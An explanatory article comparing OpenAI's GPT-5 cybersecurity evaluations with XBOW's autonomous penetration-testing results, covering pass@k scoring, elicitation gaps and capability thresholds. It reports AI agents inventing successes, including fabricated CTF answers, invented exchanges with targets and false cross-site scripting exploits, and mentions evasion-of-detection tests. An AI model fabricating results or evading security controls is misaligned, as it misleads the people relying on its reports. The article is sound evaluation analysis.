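# Autonomous penetration-testing platforms built on frontier language models, and how their results compare with developers' own tests

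## What a penetration-testing platform does and how its success is scored

Autonomous penetration-testing platforms are software products that use large language models to look for security holes in computer systems, with the owner's permission and without a person directing each step. In August 2025, two measurements of one model, GPT-5, appeared eight days apart and seemed to disagree. OpenAI's safety tests, reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), found GPT-5 about as good at hacking as its predecessor, o3. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) then reported, in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, that GPT-5 had roughly doubled the performance of the platform their company, XBOW, sells.

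De Moor and Ziegler did not dispute OpenAI's figures. OpenAI tested the model with a fairly simple set of tools, while XBOW tested a commercial product that used the model, on different targets, and counted successes differently.

### Penetration tests, with and without the source code

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that an attacker could exploit. Most definitions of *vulnerability* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary share this core meaning. An exploit is a means of using that weakness. For example, if a web shop's server doesn't check who is requesting an invoice, the shop has a vulnerability, and a request that retrieves another customer's invoice is an exploit.

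In a penetration test, assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's defences. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing begins, the parties agree on goals and rules, management gives its approval, and the client lists the systems that are off limits. Most tests then look for combinations of vulnerabilities, because two or three small faults together can give an attacker more access than any one alone. In the attack phase, assessors try to exploit suspected vulnerabilities to prove that they are real. This proof is useful because ordinary vulnerability scanners, which compare the software they detect with databases of known faults, raise many false alarms. The attack phase also carries the most risk, since it can damage the system under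 test.

Penetration testing requires experts, who are scarce. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, puts the price of one comprehensive test at 2,500 to 50,000 dollars and notes that hourly billing limits about 71% of projects to a single week. The results describe a system that may change the week after. These limits explain the commercial interest in software that could test continuously.

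The task depends heavily on how much the tester knows beforehand. In white-box testing the tester reads the source code, while in black-box testing the tester has only what an outsider can reach and must probe for the rest. Grey-box testing falls in between. NIST considers white-box techniques more efficient for finding faults in custom software, but they miss faults in the connections between components and those that arise only when the program is installed and configured. Results from one setting therefore don't apply to the other.

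### From a language model to a platform

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a scaffold or a harness, reads some of that text as a command, runs the command on a computer, returns the output to the model and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

The program surrounding the model can be quite small. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a working scaffold for penetration-testing research in 630 lines of code. The scaffold lets a model control one machine inside a test network, tracks the plan and what the model has learned, and logs everything. Three other research prototypes that Happe and Cito measured had about 1,800 to 9,100 lines of core code. They kept theirs short because existing systems bundle their architecture, prompts and tools together,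 which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the extra components add over a simple agent.

Much of that machinery deals with memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and security tools produce a lot of it. In the systems that Peng and colleagues surveyed, the work usually falls into planning, execution and summarising, which may be done by one agent or split among several. Some systems add another agent that assigns tasks to specialists.

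According to de Moor and Ziegler, human testers use browsers and graphical programs that language models handle badly, so the commercial platform XBOW gives its agents tools with inputs and outputs that suit a model. Several agents, each specialising in one class of vulnerability, test the same target repeatedly. A central coordinator sets priorities and records what the agents have found out about the target. Separate validators check each exploit before the platform reports it.

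The last component matters because models sometimes report successes they have not had. When Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source systems on staged challenges, 8 produced a made-up answer to at least one, and replacing the underlying model with a stronger one did not fix the problem. The grader rejects wrong answers in a staged challenge, but a client has no answer key, so an engineer has to spend time investigating each false report.

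### Where testers try an agent out

The most common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, behind a security weakness and the solver must retrieve it. The format comes from competitions between people, so a platform's results can be compared with human ones. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), for instance, entered GPT-5 in elite contests and compared its placing with those of human teams. Grading is automatic, and the tests are easy to repeat. But a CTF challenge typically consists of one small service with one intended fault, and the solver knows that a solution exists. Peng and colleagues conclude that such challenges measure mastery of particular techniques and cannot support claims about planning a whole intrusion.

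Solutions to public puzzles also circulate online and may end up in a model's training data. The survey cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented whole exchanges with the target, instead of interacting with it, in up to 38.4% of its runs on one older CTF collection. The rate of leaked solutions was 14.1%. Test builders respond by choosing recent challenges or commissioning new ones. XBOW had outside firms write 104 original challenges and kept them confidential until their release. Secrecy postpones the problem, because a published challenge can enter the next model's training data.

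A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent must carry an intrusion through several steps, using what it gains on one machine to reach the next. This tests planning and persistence more than a single puzzle does. Ranges are expensive to build and maintain, so they are few and fairly small; one of the larger research sets has ten environments of 25 to 50 machines each. They also become less useful as agents improve. Happe and Cito ran two frontier models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, with their 630-line scaffold against a widely used simulated company network, and each model took over all three of its domains in three runs out of five. A range that a minimal scaffold can beat this often can measure little further progress. Happe and Cito liken the network to a small firm's badly maintained one, and they suggest active defenders as one way to make its successors harder.

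Some tests use known vulnerabilities in real applications, which makes them more realistic than puzzles. The builders take a fault from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), install the unrepaired version of the software in a sealed environment, and see whether the agent can exploit it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes one such set, CVE-Bench, alongside CTF challenges and a cyber range. If the builders know every fault they planted or preserved, they can calculate a miss rate, the share of known vulnerabilities that the agent fails to find. The collections are small (CVE-Bench has 40 environments) and lean towards open-source programs, because researchers can rarely reconstruct faults in closed-source ones. They mostly measure whether an agent can exploit a particular documented fault, which is a narrower skill than finding an undocumented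 one.

The last kind of target is a live system, one in actual use whose owner has given permission for testing. XBOW ran its agent on targets from HackerOne, a service through which organisations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Live systems are the most realistic targets, and no one has ensured that they contain a vulnerability to find. Because no one knows how many vulnerabilities they contain, testers can't calculate what share the agent missed. They can count what it found or compare that with what another agent found on the same systems, but both figures depend heavily on which systems they chose. Live systems also change between runs, which makes a test difficult to repeat exactly.

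### Counting success over several attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times. A common way to sum up the results is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

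pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that solves a task on 10% of attempts has a pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, of 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. The measure therefore gives high scores to agents that rarely succeed. It also barely separates agents with higher success rates, since doubling the rate from 20% to 40% raises pass@12 only from 93% to 99.8%.

In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what became the standard estimator. The tester makes n attempts, at least as many as k, and counts the c that succeed. Then

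pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures; what remains is the share with at least one success. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

For GPT-5, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each CTF challenge and 30 at each cyber-range scenario. It scored both by pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts picked at random from those made is a success. A single successful attempt therefore gives a pass@12 of 75% (12/16) on a CTF challenge and 40% (12/30) on a cyber-range scenario.

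| Successful attempts | pass@12 from 16 attempts | pass@12 from 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 2 | 95% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 80% |

Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate straight into the first formula biases the estimate downwards. For one success in 16, it gives 54% instead of 75%.

The estimator is right on average, but its score on a single task can vary widely. The agent with the 10% success rate has a 19% chance of failing all 16 attempts, which would give it a score of zero on that task, while a single success would give it 75%. These swings largely cancel out over a hundred challenges, but not over a handful of range scenarios.

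*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula assumes the attempts are independent and n is reasonably large relative to k. Sixteen attempts is rather few for estimating pass@12. The attempts are also not independent if a platform's agents share what they have learned about a target.

Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k amounts to picking the best of k attempts with the help of an oracle that already knows the right answer. In their programming tests, a model produced at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of problems. When they submitted only the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. This affects comparisons between a developer's test and a commercial product. In a CTF challenge the flag serves as the oracle, but a live target has none, so a platform that makes many attempts benefits from them only as far as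 its validators can tell a real exploit from a false one.

### Thresholds and the elicitation gap

Developers run these tests mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to adding protections. OpenAI calls the relevant level "High" in its Preparedness Framework, and judged that the GPT-5 series did not reach it in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, was the company's first general-purpose model with protections for that level. Google's nearest counterpart, which *Gemini 2.5* (2025) sets out, is reached when a model helps significantly with high-impact attacks and cuts their overall cost by a factor of ten or more.

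Whether a model crosses such a line depends partly on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is their effort to bring out a model's best performance through better instructions, tools, a better scaffold, or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. This gap can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, with no change to the model itself, scored 33% on a programming benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. That result covers only one model on one benchmark, and it measures programming rather than hacking.

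METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives advice on such gaps in its testing guide because they can keep a score from being a meaningful estimate of ability. For safety, the direction of the error matters most. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the purpose of elicitation as putting an upper bound on what a model might do in use, including what a hostile person could get out of it by building a scaffold or training it further. A test with modest elicitation gives a lower bound. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called its CTF results likely "lower bounds" that more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise substantially. De Moor and Ziegler quoted that sentence and presented their platform as a demonstration of it.

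## How OpenAI tested GPT-5's hacking ability before release

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. It released GPT-5 and its system card on 7 August 2025. In the cybersecurity section, OpenAI assessed whether GPT-5 had reached the level of ability at which the company had promised to add safeguards. It did not try to measure how useful the model would be inside a security product.

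### The level OpenAI was testing for

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

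OpenAI reads "automated discovery and exploitation" more narrowly than the work a penetration-testing platform does for its clients, though the two sound similar. In its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, OpenAI wrote that vulnerabilities in web applications have limited operational relevance compared with those in the underlying system or its kernel, the core of an operating system. By that standard, a model could get much better at breaking into websites and still be well short of High.

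Under the framework, OpenAI's tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model, so they should use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the High level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores along with other evidence. If the scores stay under the thresholds, the committee may conclude that the model is not High without asking for further study.

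### Which models OpenAI ran, and under what conditions

GPT-5 is a family of models, with a router that picks one for each request. The cyber results are for gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model and successor to o3, and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI compared these two models with o3 and ChatGPT agent, a system it had released in July.

OpenAI tried different prompts, scaffolding and extra training, where it thought them relevant, to bring out more of the model's ability. The extra training included making a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the released model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also ran all its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest verbosity the model had learned in training, above the "high" setting available to customers. In that respect, the model OpenAI tested had an advantage over the one XBOW could buy.

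OpenAI said that a helpful-only variant produced the scores on some of the biology tests, but it did not say which variant it used for the CTF challenges and the cyber range. This could matter because a model that refuses part of a test scores below its ability. Microsoft testers, whose findings are in the card, reported that gpt-5-thinking typically refused explicit requests for working attack code. In the card for o3, OpenAI had published cyber-range results both with and without refusals.

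The card also discusses no cyber results for gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI ran that setting on its biology tests because GPT-5 was close to the High level there and parallel computing can raise some scores. For its general safety tests, OpenAI considered the ordinary setting a strong proxy for the pro one. That may well hold for cybersecurity too, but under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to test the most capable settings.

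### Capture-the-flag challenges

OpenAI's first cyber test used more than 100 public CTF challenges. They covered web applications, cryptography, attacks on running programs, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart) and miscellaneous problems. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Challenges at the upper two levels required combining at least two steps and could not be solved just by copying a textbook example.

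GPT-5 worked on a Linux machine with common security tools installed. A harness let it call those tools and run other commands. OpenAI doesn't mention any specialised agents, central coordinator or separate validators like those XBOW uses.

OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and scored them by pass@12. It describes this as the score "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt) but does not explain the phrase. Under the standard estimator, a challenge solved in one of 16 attempts scores 75%. If OpenAI instead picked the 12 best attempts, the same challenge would score 100%.

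Neither GPT-5 model improved on its predecessors. ChatGPT agent had the highest score at the collegiate level and o3 at the professional level. De Moor and Ziegler read OpenAI's chart as placing both GPT-5 models slightly below o3. The differences are probably too small to support a ranking. With a set of this size, each of the three levels may have only a few dozen challenges. The confidence intervals OpenAI describes are for pass@1 and reflect only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same challenges. A different selection of challenges could shift the scores further.

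The text of the card gives no percentages for this test, but OpenAI's December post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports a score of 27% for GPT-5, compared with 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The November card covers only professional-level challenges, so the 27% is presumably GPT-5's score at that level.

This 27% isn't comparable with the 59% that OpenAI reported for o3 on professional challenges in April, because OpenAI rebuilt the collection in July, adding more recent challenges and removing trivial ones. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so OpenAI ran o3 again to get a fair baseline. GPT-5 roughly matched o3's results from those later runs.

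### The cyber range

OpenAI expanded its set of cyber-range scenarios from two for o3 to five for GPT-5. It rated one of the five, set in an online retailer's network, as medium difficulty because the model had to link a series of actions and also show deep knowledge of at least one kind of attack. The other four, rated light, required only one of these. They involved gaining higher privileges in a small network, setting up communication with an isolated machine, misusing cloud credentials, and tampering with shared content.

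OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times in each of two conditions. In the normal condition, the model received only a goal and a login key. In the other, it also received a rough plan as a hint. The main score was pass@12 without hints. For o3, OpenAI had included a third condition in which the model received part of the solution code, but it dropped this for GPT-5 because the task had become too easy.

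| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Solved none | Slightly below gpt-5-thinking |
| ChatGPT agent | Solved one light scenario, once in 30 attempts | Better than gpt-5-thinking on the light scenarios |
| gpt-5-thinking | Solved none | Solved two light scenarios, infrequently |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Solved one light scenario, twice in 30 attempts | Solved three light scenarios, one of them consistently, and the medium one |

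The four models made a total of 600 attempts without hints. Three of those attempts succeeded, all in the small-network scenario. Pass@12 in that scenario works out at 65% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (two successes), 40% for ChatGPT agent (one) and zero for gpt-5-thinking. Three successes are too few to rank the models reliably. If two successes fell at random among the 60 attempts by the two GPT-5 models, both would go to the same model about half the time.

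A run of failures also doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has about a one-in-five chance of failing 30 times in a row. ChatGPT agent failed the small-network scenario in all 16 attempts reported in its own system card in July. OpenAI attributed its single success in August to the larger number of attempts.

The results with hints show clearer differences between the models. The smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved four of the five scenarios and was the first model to solve the online retailer scenario. The larger gpt-5-thinking solved two, and only infrequently. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking typically made shorter attempts, but it reported no experiment to check this. If so, the larger model's low score partly reflects how long it kept working, which can depend on the software around a model as well as on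 the model itself.

Results from November fit this explanation. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed the four scenarios that OpenAI listed GPT-5 as failing (three light ones and the online retailer). OpenAI said that better handling of long tasks was one of the main causes of the newer model's gains in cybersecurity. It had let the model continue through up to ten context windows, each holding as much text as the model can take in at once. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of working longer.

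### The outside test by Pattern Labs

OpenAI also asked Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, to test GPT-5. Pattern Labs used its own challenges, in which the model again had to retrieve a hidden flag. Evasion challenges tested whether the model could avoid detection by security controls. Network attack simulations tested how well it could explore a network and use common attack methods. A third group covered finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, including code analysis and cryptography.

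The model had 50 turns per challenge, and Pattern Labs used elicitation techniques meant to maximise its performance. Pattern Labs ran each challenge several times and reported average success rates. It had tested o3 on the same three types of challenge in April. OpenAI published a later count for GPT-5 in November.

| Result | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, November 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
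| Evasion, average success | 51% | 51% | not reported |
| Network attack simulation, average success | 29% | 49% | not reported |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation, average success | 29% | 35% | not reported |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 8 of 14 | 11 of 17 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 |

Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 was better at offensive tasks than o3. Most of the gain was in the network simulations, where the average success rate rose by 20 percentage points. It rose by 6 points in vulnerability discovery and exploitation and not at all in evasion. The number of challenges solved rose only from 23 of 36 to 25 of 36. The April and August sets were not quite identical (their numbers of easy and medium challenges differed), so small changes are weak evidence of improvement. Pattern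 Labs also had more direct evidence, since GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 had failed and did better on those that both could solve.

In its own account of the work, Irregular judged GPT-5 "smarter than previous models" but not a dependable offensive tool. The model could plan a series of actions and carry them out precisely, sometimes with creative solutions. At other times it identified the right path but failed to follow it, either because it doubted the path would work or because it tried simpler ideas that didn't work. Irregular had reported a similar weakness after testing o3 and o4-mini, which sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it.

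### Two comparisons with o3 in one card

The card reports that GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 in OpenAI's own tests and better than o3 in an outside test by Pattern Labs. De Moor and Ziegler cited only the internal tests when they contrasted their results with OpenAI's. The contrast would have been smaller if they had included Pattern Labs' finding, though that test did not show anything close to a doubling of overall performance.

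Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. If a model's success rate on a challenge rises from 30% to 50%, the average success rate that Pattern Labs used rises by 20 points, but OpenAI's pass@12 hardly changes because it was already close to 100%. OpenAI's measure is therefore poor at detecting gains in consistency, such as better performance on challenges that both models could solve.

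On the cyber range, by contrast, the scenarios without hints were so hard for these models that almost every attempt failed, so a moderate improvement could easily go undetected. Pattern Labs' challenges varied more in difficulty, and the models solved many of them some of the time.

Scoring can't explain all of the difference, since GPT-5 also solved challenges that o3 had not. The two testers also used different challenges and elicitation methods, and neither published enough detail to show how much each difference contributed. The results are compatible, because GPT-5 could be better than o3 at some kinds of hacking and no better on OpenAI's CTF collection.

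### Why OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was not "High"

OpenAI called gpt-5-thinking-mini's range results technically impressive, but noted that the one scenario the model solved unaided required little depth of skill and that the model needed considerable help with the others. Pattern Labs similarly concluded that gpt-5-thinking would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker, as it had for o3. In wording close to the framework's definition of High, it added that the model could not run a whole operation alone against a reasonably well-defended target, and did not make it possible to find and exploit the vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

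Pattern Labs based its conclusion on GPT-5's failure to solve any of the four hard challenges it was given. According to the November count, GPT-5 solved one of six hard challenges. This would hardly overturn the conclusion, but it shows how limited the evidence from four challenges was.

The main argument in OpenAI's favour is that its tests were easier than real operations, so a model that rarely gets through an undefended practice network seems unlikely to automate attacks on hardened ones. OpenAI explained in November that its range had no defenders or monitoring that might interrupt an intrusion, and that its networks lacked the clutter that builds up in real ones. CTF challenges test isolated skills along prepared paths. OpenAI therefore considers excellent results on such tests necessary for a High rating, but not sufficient.

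That argument depends on the tests having brought out most of what the model could do, and OpenAI warned that they might not have. It said that scaffolding, further training, longer attempts or new ways of interacting with the model might reveal abilities that its own tests and those of its partners had missed. The sentence about "lower bounds" that de Moor and Ziegler quoted from the CTF results also appears, word for word, in the cards for o3 and ChatGPT agent. It describes a general limit of OpenAI's method and does not suggest that OpenAI had noticed untapped ability in GPT-5.

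The caveat still weakens the verdict, because a lower bound below the threshold does not show that the model itself is below it, unless there is some reason to think that the remaining gap is small. In the framework, OpenAI commits to accounting for this uncertainty in its assessments, but the GPT-5 card does not state how large an allowance it made. The harness described in the card for the cyber tests also does not seem to be the best available scaffold, though it is debatable whether a private commercial platform such as XBOW's should count as "available", since an attacker might have no access to it.

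The comparison with o3 is even less reliable. If both models' scores are valid lower bounds, they still don't limit how far apart the models' abilities could be. GPT-5 and o3 could perform similarly with a simple harness but very differently with a better one, if GPT-5 makes better use of the additional software.

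## What XBOW found when it put GPT-5 into its platform

XBOW designs its platform to work with models from any developer, so it can swap models and see what changes. After OpenAI released GPT-5, XBOW made it the platform's exploit-crafting engine, the part that tries to turn a suspected weakness into a working exploit. On 15 August 2025, De Moor and Ziegler published results comparing GPT-5 with the previous engine, a combination of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini that they described as XBOW's best so far.

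| Measure | Sonnet/Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other agent's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median steps needed to craft an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives in tests for file-read vulnerabilities | 18% | none |
| Live targets breached in the same time | not stated | nearly twice as many |

### The internal benchmark

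The 55% and 79% come from a private benchmark, separate from the 104 challenges that XBOW commissioned and later released. XBOW (2024) reported solving 85% of those challenges, and its agents later became too good at them for the set to be much use. According to XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys* (2025), the company then collected harder tasks from open-source projects where it had run its platform.

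In each benchmark task, XBOW points the agent to one part of an application and tells it what type of vulnerability to look for. Ziegler (2026) explained in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that the agent passes only if it produces a validated exploit within 80 actions, such as running a command or script. The benchmark therefore covers one stage of a penetration test. It leaves out choosing where to look in a large application, which other parts of the platform handle in a real test.

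According to *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026), the tasks are also limited to applications in which XBOW had already found a vulnerability, frozen at the vulnerable version. They exclude vulnerabilities that no XBOW agent had ever found, so a 21% failure rate does not measure how many of those GPT-5 would miss. The selection may have favoured the older models, if they made the original finds. However, a newer model is more likely to have been trained on public descriptions of the flaws. De Moor and Ziegler discuss neither possibility.

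The earlier engine was a demanding baseline. In July, XBOW had reported that two runs of the Sonnet/Gemini combination, counting a task as passed if either run succeeded, reached 68.8%, well below GPT-5's 79%. XBOW's progress chart also shows the combination ahead of either model alone. Kellogg's *GPT-5 is massively better at offensive cybersecurity (hacking & pen testing)* includes a text description of the chart that puts Sonnet 4.0 alone at about 45% and Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model, at just under 60%. The Opus figure would make GPT-5's lead over the best earlier result closer to 20 points than 24. These readings are approximate, since the description puts GPT-5 at about 85%, not 79%.

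XBOW's later figures are harder to reconcile with the 79%. In *GPT-5.5* (April 2026), Ziegler put GPT-5's miss rate at 40%, almost double the 21% that August's figure implied, and did not explain the difference. XBOW may have changed the benchmark.

### What counts as a step

The fall from 24 steps to 17 suggests that GPT-5 wasted less effort, but its steps may also have been larger. De Moor and Ziegler observed GPT-5 putting long sequences of commands into a single step, while most other models were more cautious. GPT-5 could therefore have needed fewer steps to do the same amount of work.

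XBOW ran into this problem itself in 2026. When Ziegler compared Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor over a fixed number of steps, the newer model found fewer vulnerabilities because it took smaller steps. It did better when he compared the two by the amount of text they processed, and he called the original comparison "apples to oranges". A cap of 80 steps would instead favor GPT-5, because a model that takes larger steps can do more work within the cap.

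This probably accounts for only part of GPT-5's higher pass rate. Half of the earlier agent's successes came within 24 steps, so the cap probably cut off few runs that were about to succeed. However, XBOW had noted in July that its agents still solved some tasks after step 80. The medians are also biased against GPT-5, because they appear to cover only successful runs, and GPT-5's successes presumably include harder tasks that the earlier agent failed.

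### Live systems

XBOW ran its platform on live HackerOne targets from its booth at Black Hat, a security conference, the week before the post. It then repeated the run using GPT-5 as the model, and the platform broke into nearly twice as many different targets in the same amount of time.

De Moor and Ziegler acknowledge that the time was very limited compared with a full penetration test. Under a short limit, a faster agent gets through more targets even if a slower one would eventually have found the same weaknesses, so we can't tell from this result whether GPT-5 would still find twice as much in a test lasting several days. The result also counts targets, not vulnerabilities, so finding a second vulnerability in the same system doesn't raise the total.

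Another comparison, apparently also on live systems, looked at individual vulnerabilities. In a single run each, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the previous agent had found, while the previous agent found only 23% of those that the GPT-5 agent had found. Neither percentage is the share of all vulnerabilities that an agent would detect, because both exclude vulnerabilities that neither agent had found.

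These two percentages imply a larger gap than the count of targets does. If each list came from one run, the vulnerabilities common to both would make up 70% of the earlier agent's list and 23% of GPT-5's, so GPT-5's list would be about three times as long (0.70 / 0.23 ≈ 3.0). De Moor and Ziegler do not say how they compiled the lists, which may instead combine several runs. In real penetration tests, XBOW gives its agents several attempts at a target. This might narrow the gap, since an agent that finds a vulnerability only occasionally benefits most from another try.

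The findings improved in one category but raised a new problem in another. In tests for file-read vulnerabilities, which let an outsider read files on a server, the earlier agent had a false-positive rate of 18%. GPT-5 had no false positives and almost twice as many findings. The post gives no counts, and 18% could mean 2 false reports out of 11. If GPT-5 then had none in 20, both errors would fall to the earlier agent by chance about 12% of the time. With ten times as many findings and the same error rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

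GPT-5 occasionally produced false exploits for cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers, and XBOW's validator accepted them as real. This could affect the live results if many of the breaches were of that type. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), an essay by a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, cites a colleague's finding that cross-site scripting made up 90% of XBOW's earlier HackerOne score. De Moor and Ziegler do not break down the GPT-5 count by type of vulnerability or say whether a person checked the vulnerabilities.

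### Whether performance doubled

The title of XBOW's post promises a doubling of performance. On the benchmark, the size of the gain depends on how one expresses it.

| Measure of the same result | Sonnet/Gemini | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 55% | 79% | 1.44 times as high |
| Failure rate | 45% | 21% | less than half |
| Odds of passing (pass rate / failure rate) | 1.22 | 3.76 | 3.1 times as high |

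The failure rate matters to a client who worries about what a test will miss. Ziegler later argued that the odds are often more instructive than the pass rate, and they do still show progress when pass rates approach 100%. However, most readers would take "doubling" to mean twice as many successes, which the benchmark couldn't have shown because twice 55% is more than 100%.

The doubling in the title is therefore based on the live results, where GPT-5 breached "nearly twice" as many targets. De Moor and Ziegler also report more than twofold gains on benchmarks and in real use. On the benchmark, only the failure rate and the odds changed that much. The claim about real use fits the comparison of vulnerability lists but not the number of targets breached.

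### How XBOW explains the gain

GPT-5 had modest results on its own, and De Moor and Ziegler argue that their platform's tools, specialised agents and coordinator did much to make it very capable.

The earlier engine had the same tools and coordinator, so if the platform was otherwise unchanged, they can't by themselves explain why the pass rate rose from 55% to 79%. They could have contributed to the rise only if GPT-5 made better use of them.

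One possibility the post suggests is the way GPT-5 reasons. XBOW had found that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made its platform worse. They did well on puzzles they could solve by thought alone, but finding a vulnerability requires a lot of exploration. An agent running on one of them, DeepSeek R1, once thought for many minutes before contacting the website, then wrote an elaborate exploit that got none of the site's addresses right. Later models explored more. Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly with its reasoning mode switched on, and xAI's Grok 4 was the first model whose reasoning clearly helped. XBOW says GPT-5 both gathers information and anticipates what it might find.

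The other suggestion concerns the long command sequences. GPT-5 could write a script that explored a target and, depending on the result, went straight to the next stage. De Moor and Ziegler called its ability to write long scripts without errors "rather unprecedented" and suspected that OpenAI had trained it specifically for this skill.

XBOW said it was too early to know exactly why GPT-5 suited its platform so well. But it also considered it unavoidable to conclude that the model had much greater general expertise in cybersecurity, which OpenAI's tests had not fully shown. XBOW's observations suggest that a model could also pass more of the company's tasks by writing better scripts and better judging when to explore, without knowing much more about security. XBOW ran no experiment to separate these explanations.

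### Why the two results can't measure the platform's contribution

De Moor and Ziegler say they are not disputing OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI had reported that gpt-5-thinking could not solve any of its cyber-range scenarios unaided, and they reply that a powerful enough platform can supply the aid instead of a person. That is a reasonable point about what OpenAI's test left open, but XBOW did not run its platform on those scenarios, so we don't know whether it would have solved them.

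To see what each company did measure, write S(model, scaffold, tasks) for the score of a given model, in a given scaffold, on a given set of tasks. Call XBOW's internal benchmark X and OpenAI's CTF collection O. The two comparisons are then

S(GPT-5, XBOW, X) − S(Sonnet/Gemini, XBOW, X) = 79 − 55 = 24 points

S(GPT-5, OpenAI, O) − S(o3, OpenAI, O) ≈ 0

Each company kept the scaffold and the tasks the same and changed the model. Both answered the question of how GPT-5 compares with an older model in their own setting. To find out how much the platform adds to GPT-5, one would have to keep the model and the tasks the same and change the scaffold:

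S(GPT-5, XBOW, T) − S(GPT-5, simple harness, T)

where T is any one set of tasks. XBOW published the first term for its own benchmark but not the second, and OpenAI published the second for its own collection but not the first. Suppose GPT-5 in a simple harness would pass 75% of XBOW's tasks. Then the platform adds 4 points. If it would pass 40%, the platform adds 39. The published results are compatible with either. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) later compared GPT-5 in a plain coding agent with published results for specialised systems, on XBOW's public challenges.

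XBOW's argument also implies that the platform helps GPT-5 more than it helped older models such as o3. Testing this would take four scores on the same tasks:

[S(GPT-5, XBOW, T) − S(o3, XBOW, T)] − [S(GPT-5, simple harness, T) − S(o3, simple harness, T)]

A positive result would mean that GPT-5 has an advantage over o3 that appears on the platform but not in a simple harness. XBOW published no score for o3. De Moor and Ziegler write only that they "didn't get much joy" out of it. But if XBOW tried o3 on this benchmark, and the Sonnet/Gemini combination was its best engine before GPT-5, then o3 scored at most 55% and GPT-5 beat it by at least 24 points on XBOW's platform. In OpenAI's harness, the two models were about level.

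This is the best evidence in the post for XBOW's view, but XBOW and OpenAI used different tasks as well as different scaffolds. XBOW's benchmark consists of web applications, which are only one category in OpenAI's collection, and OpenAI reported its results by difficulty, not by category. If GPT-5 improved on o3 mainly at attacking web applications, a simple scaffold might have shown a similar jump on XBOW's tasks.

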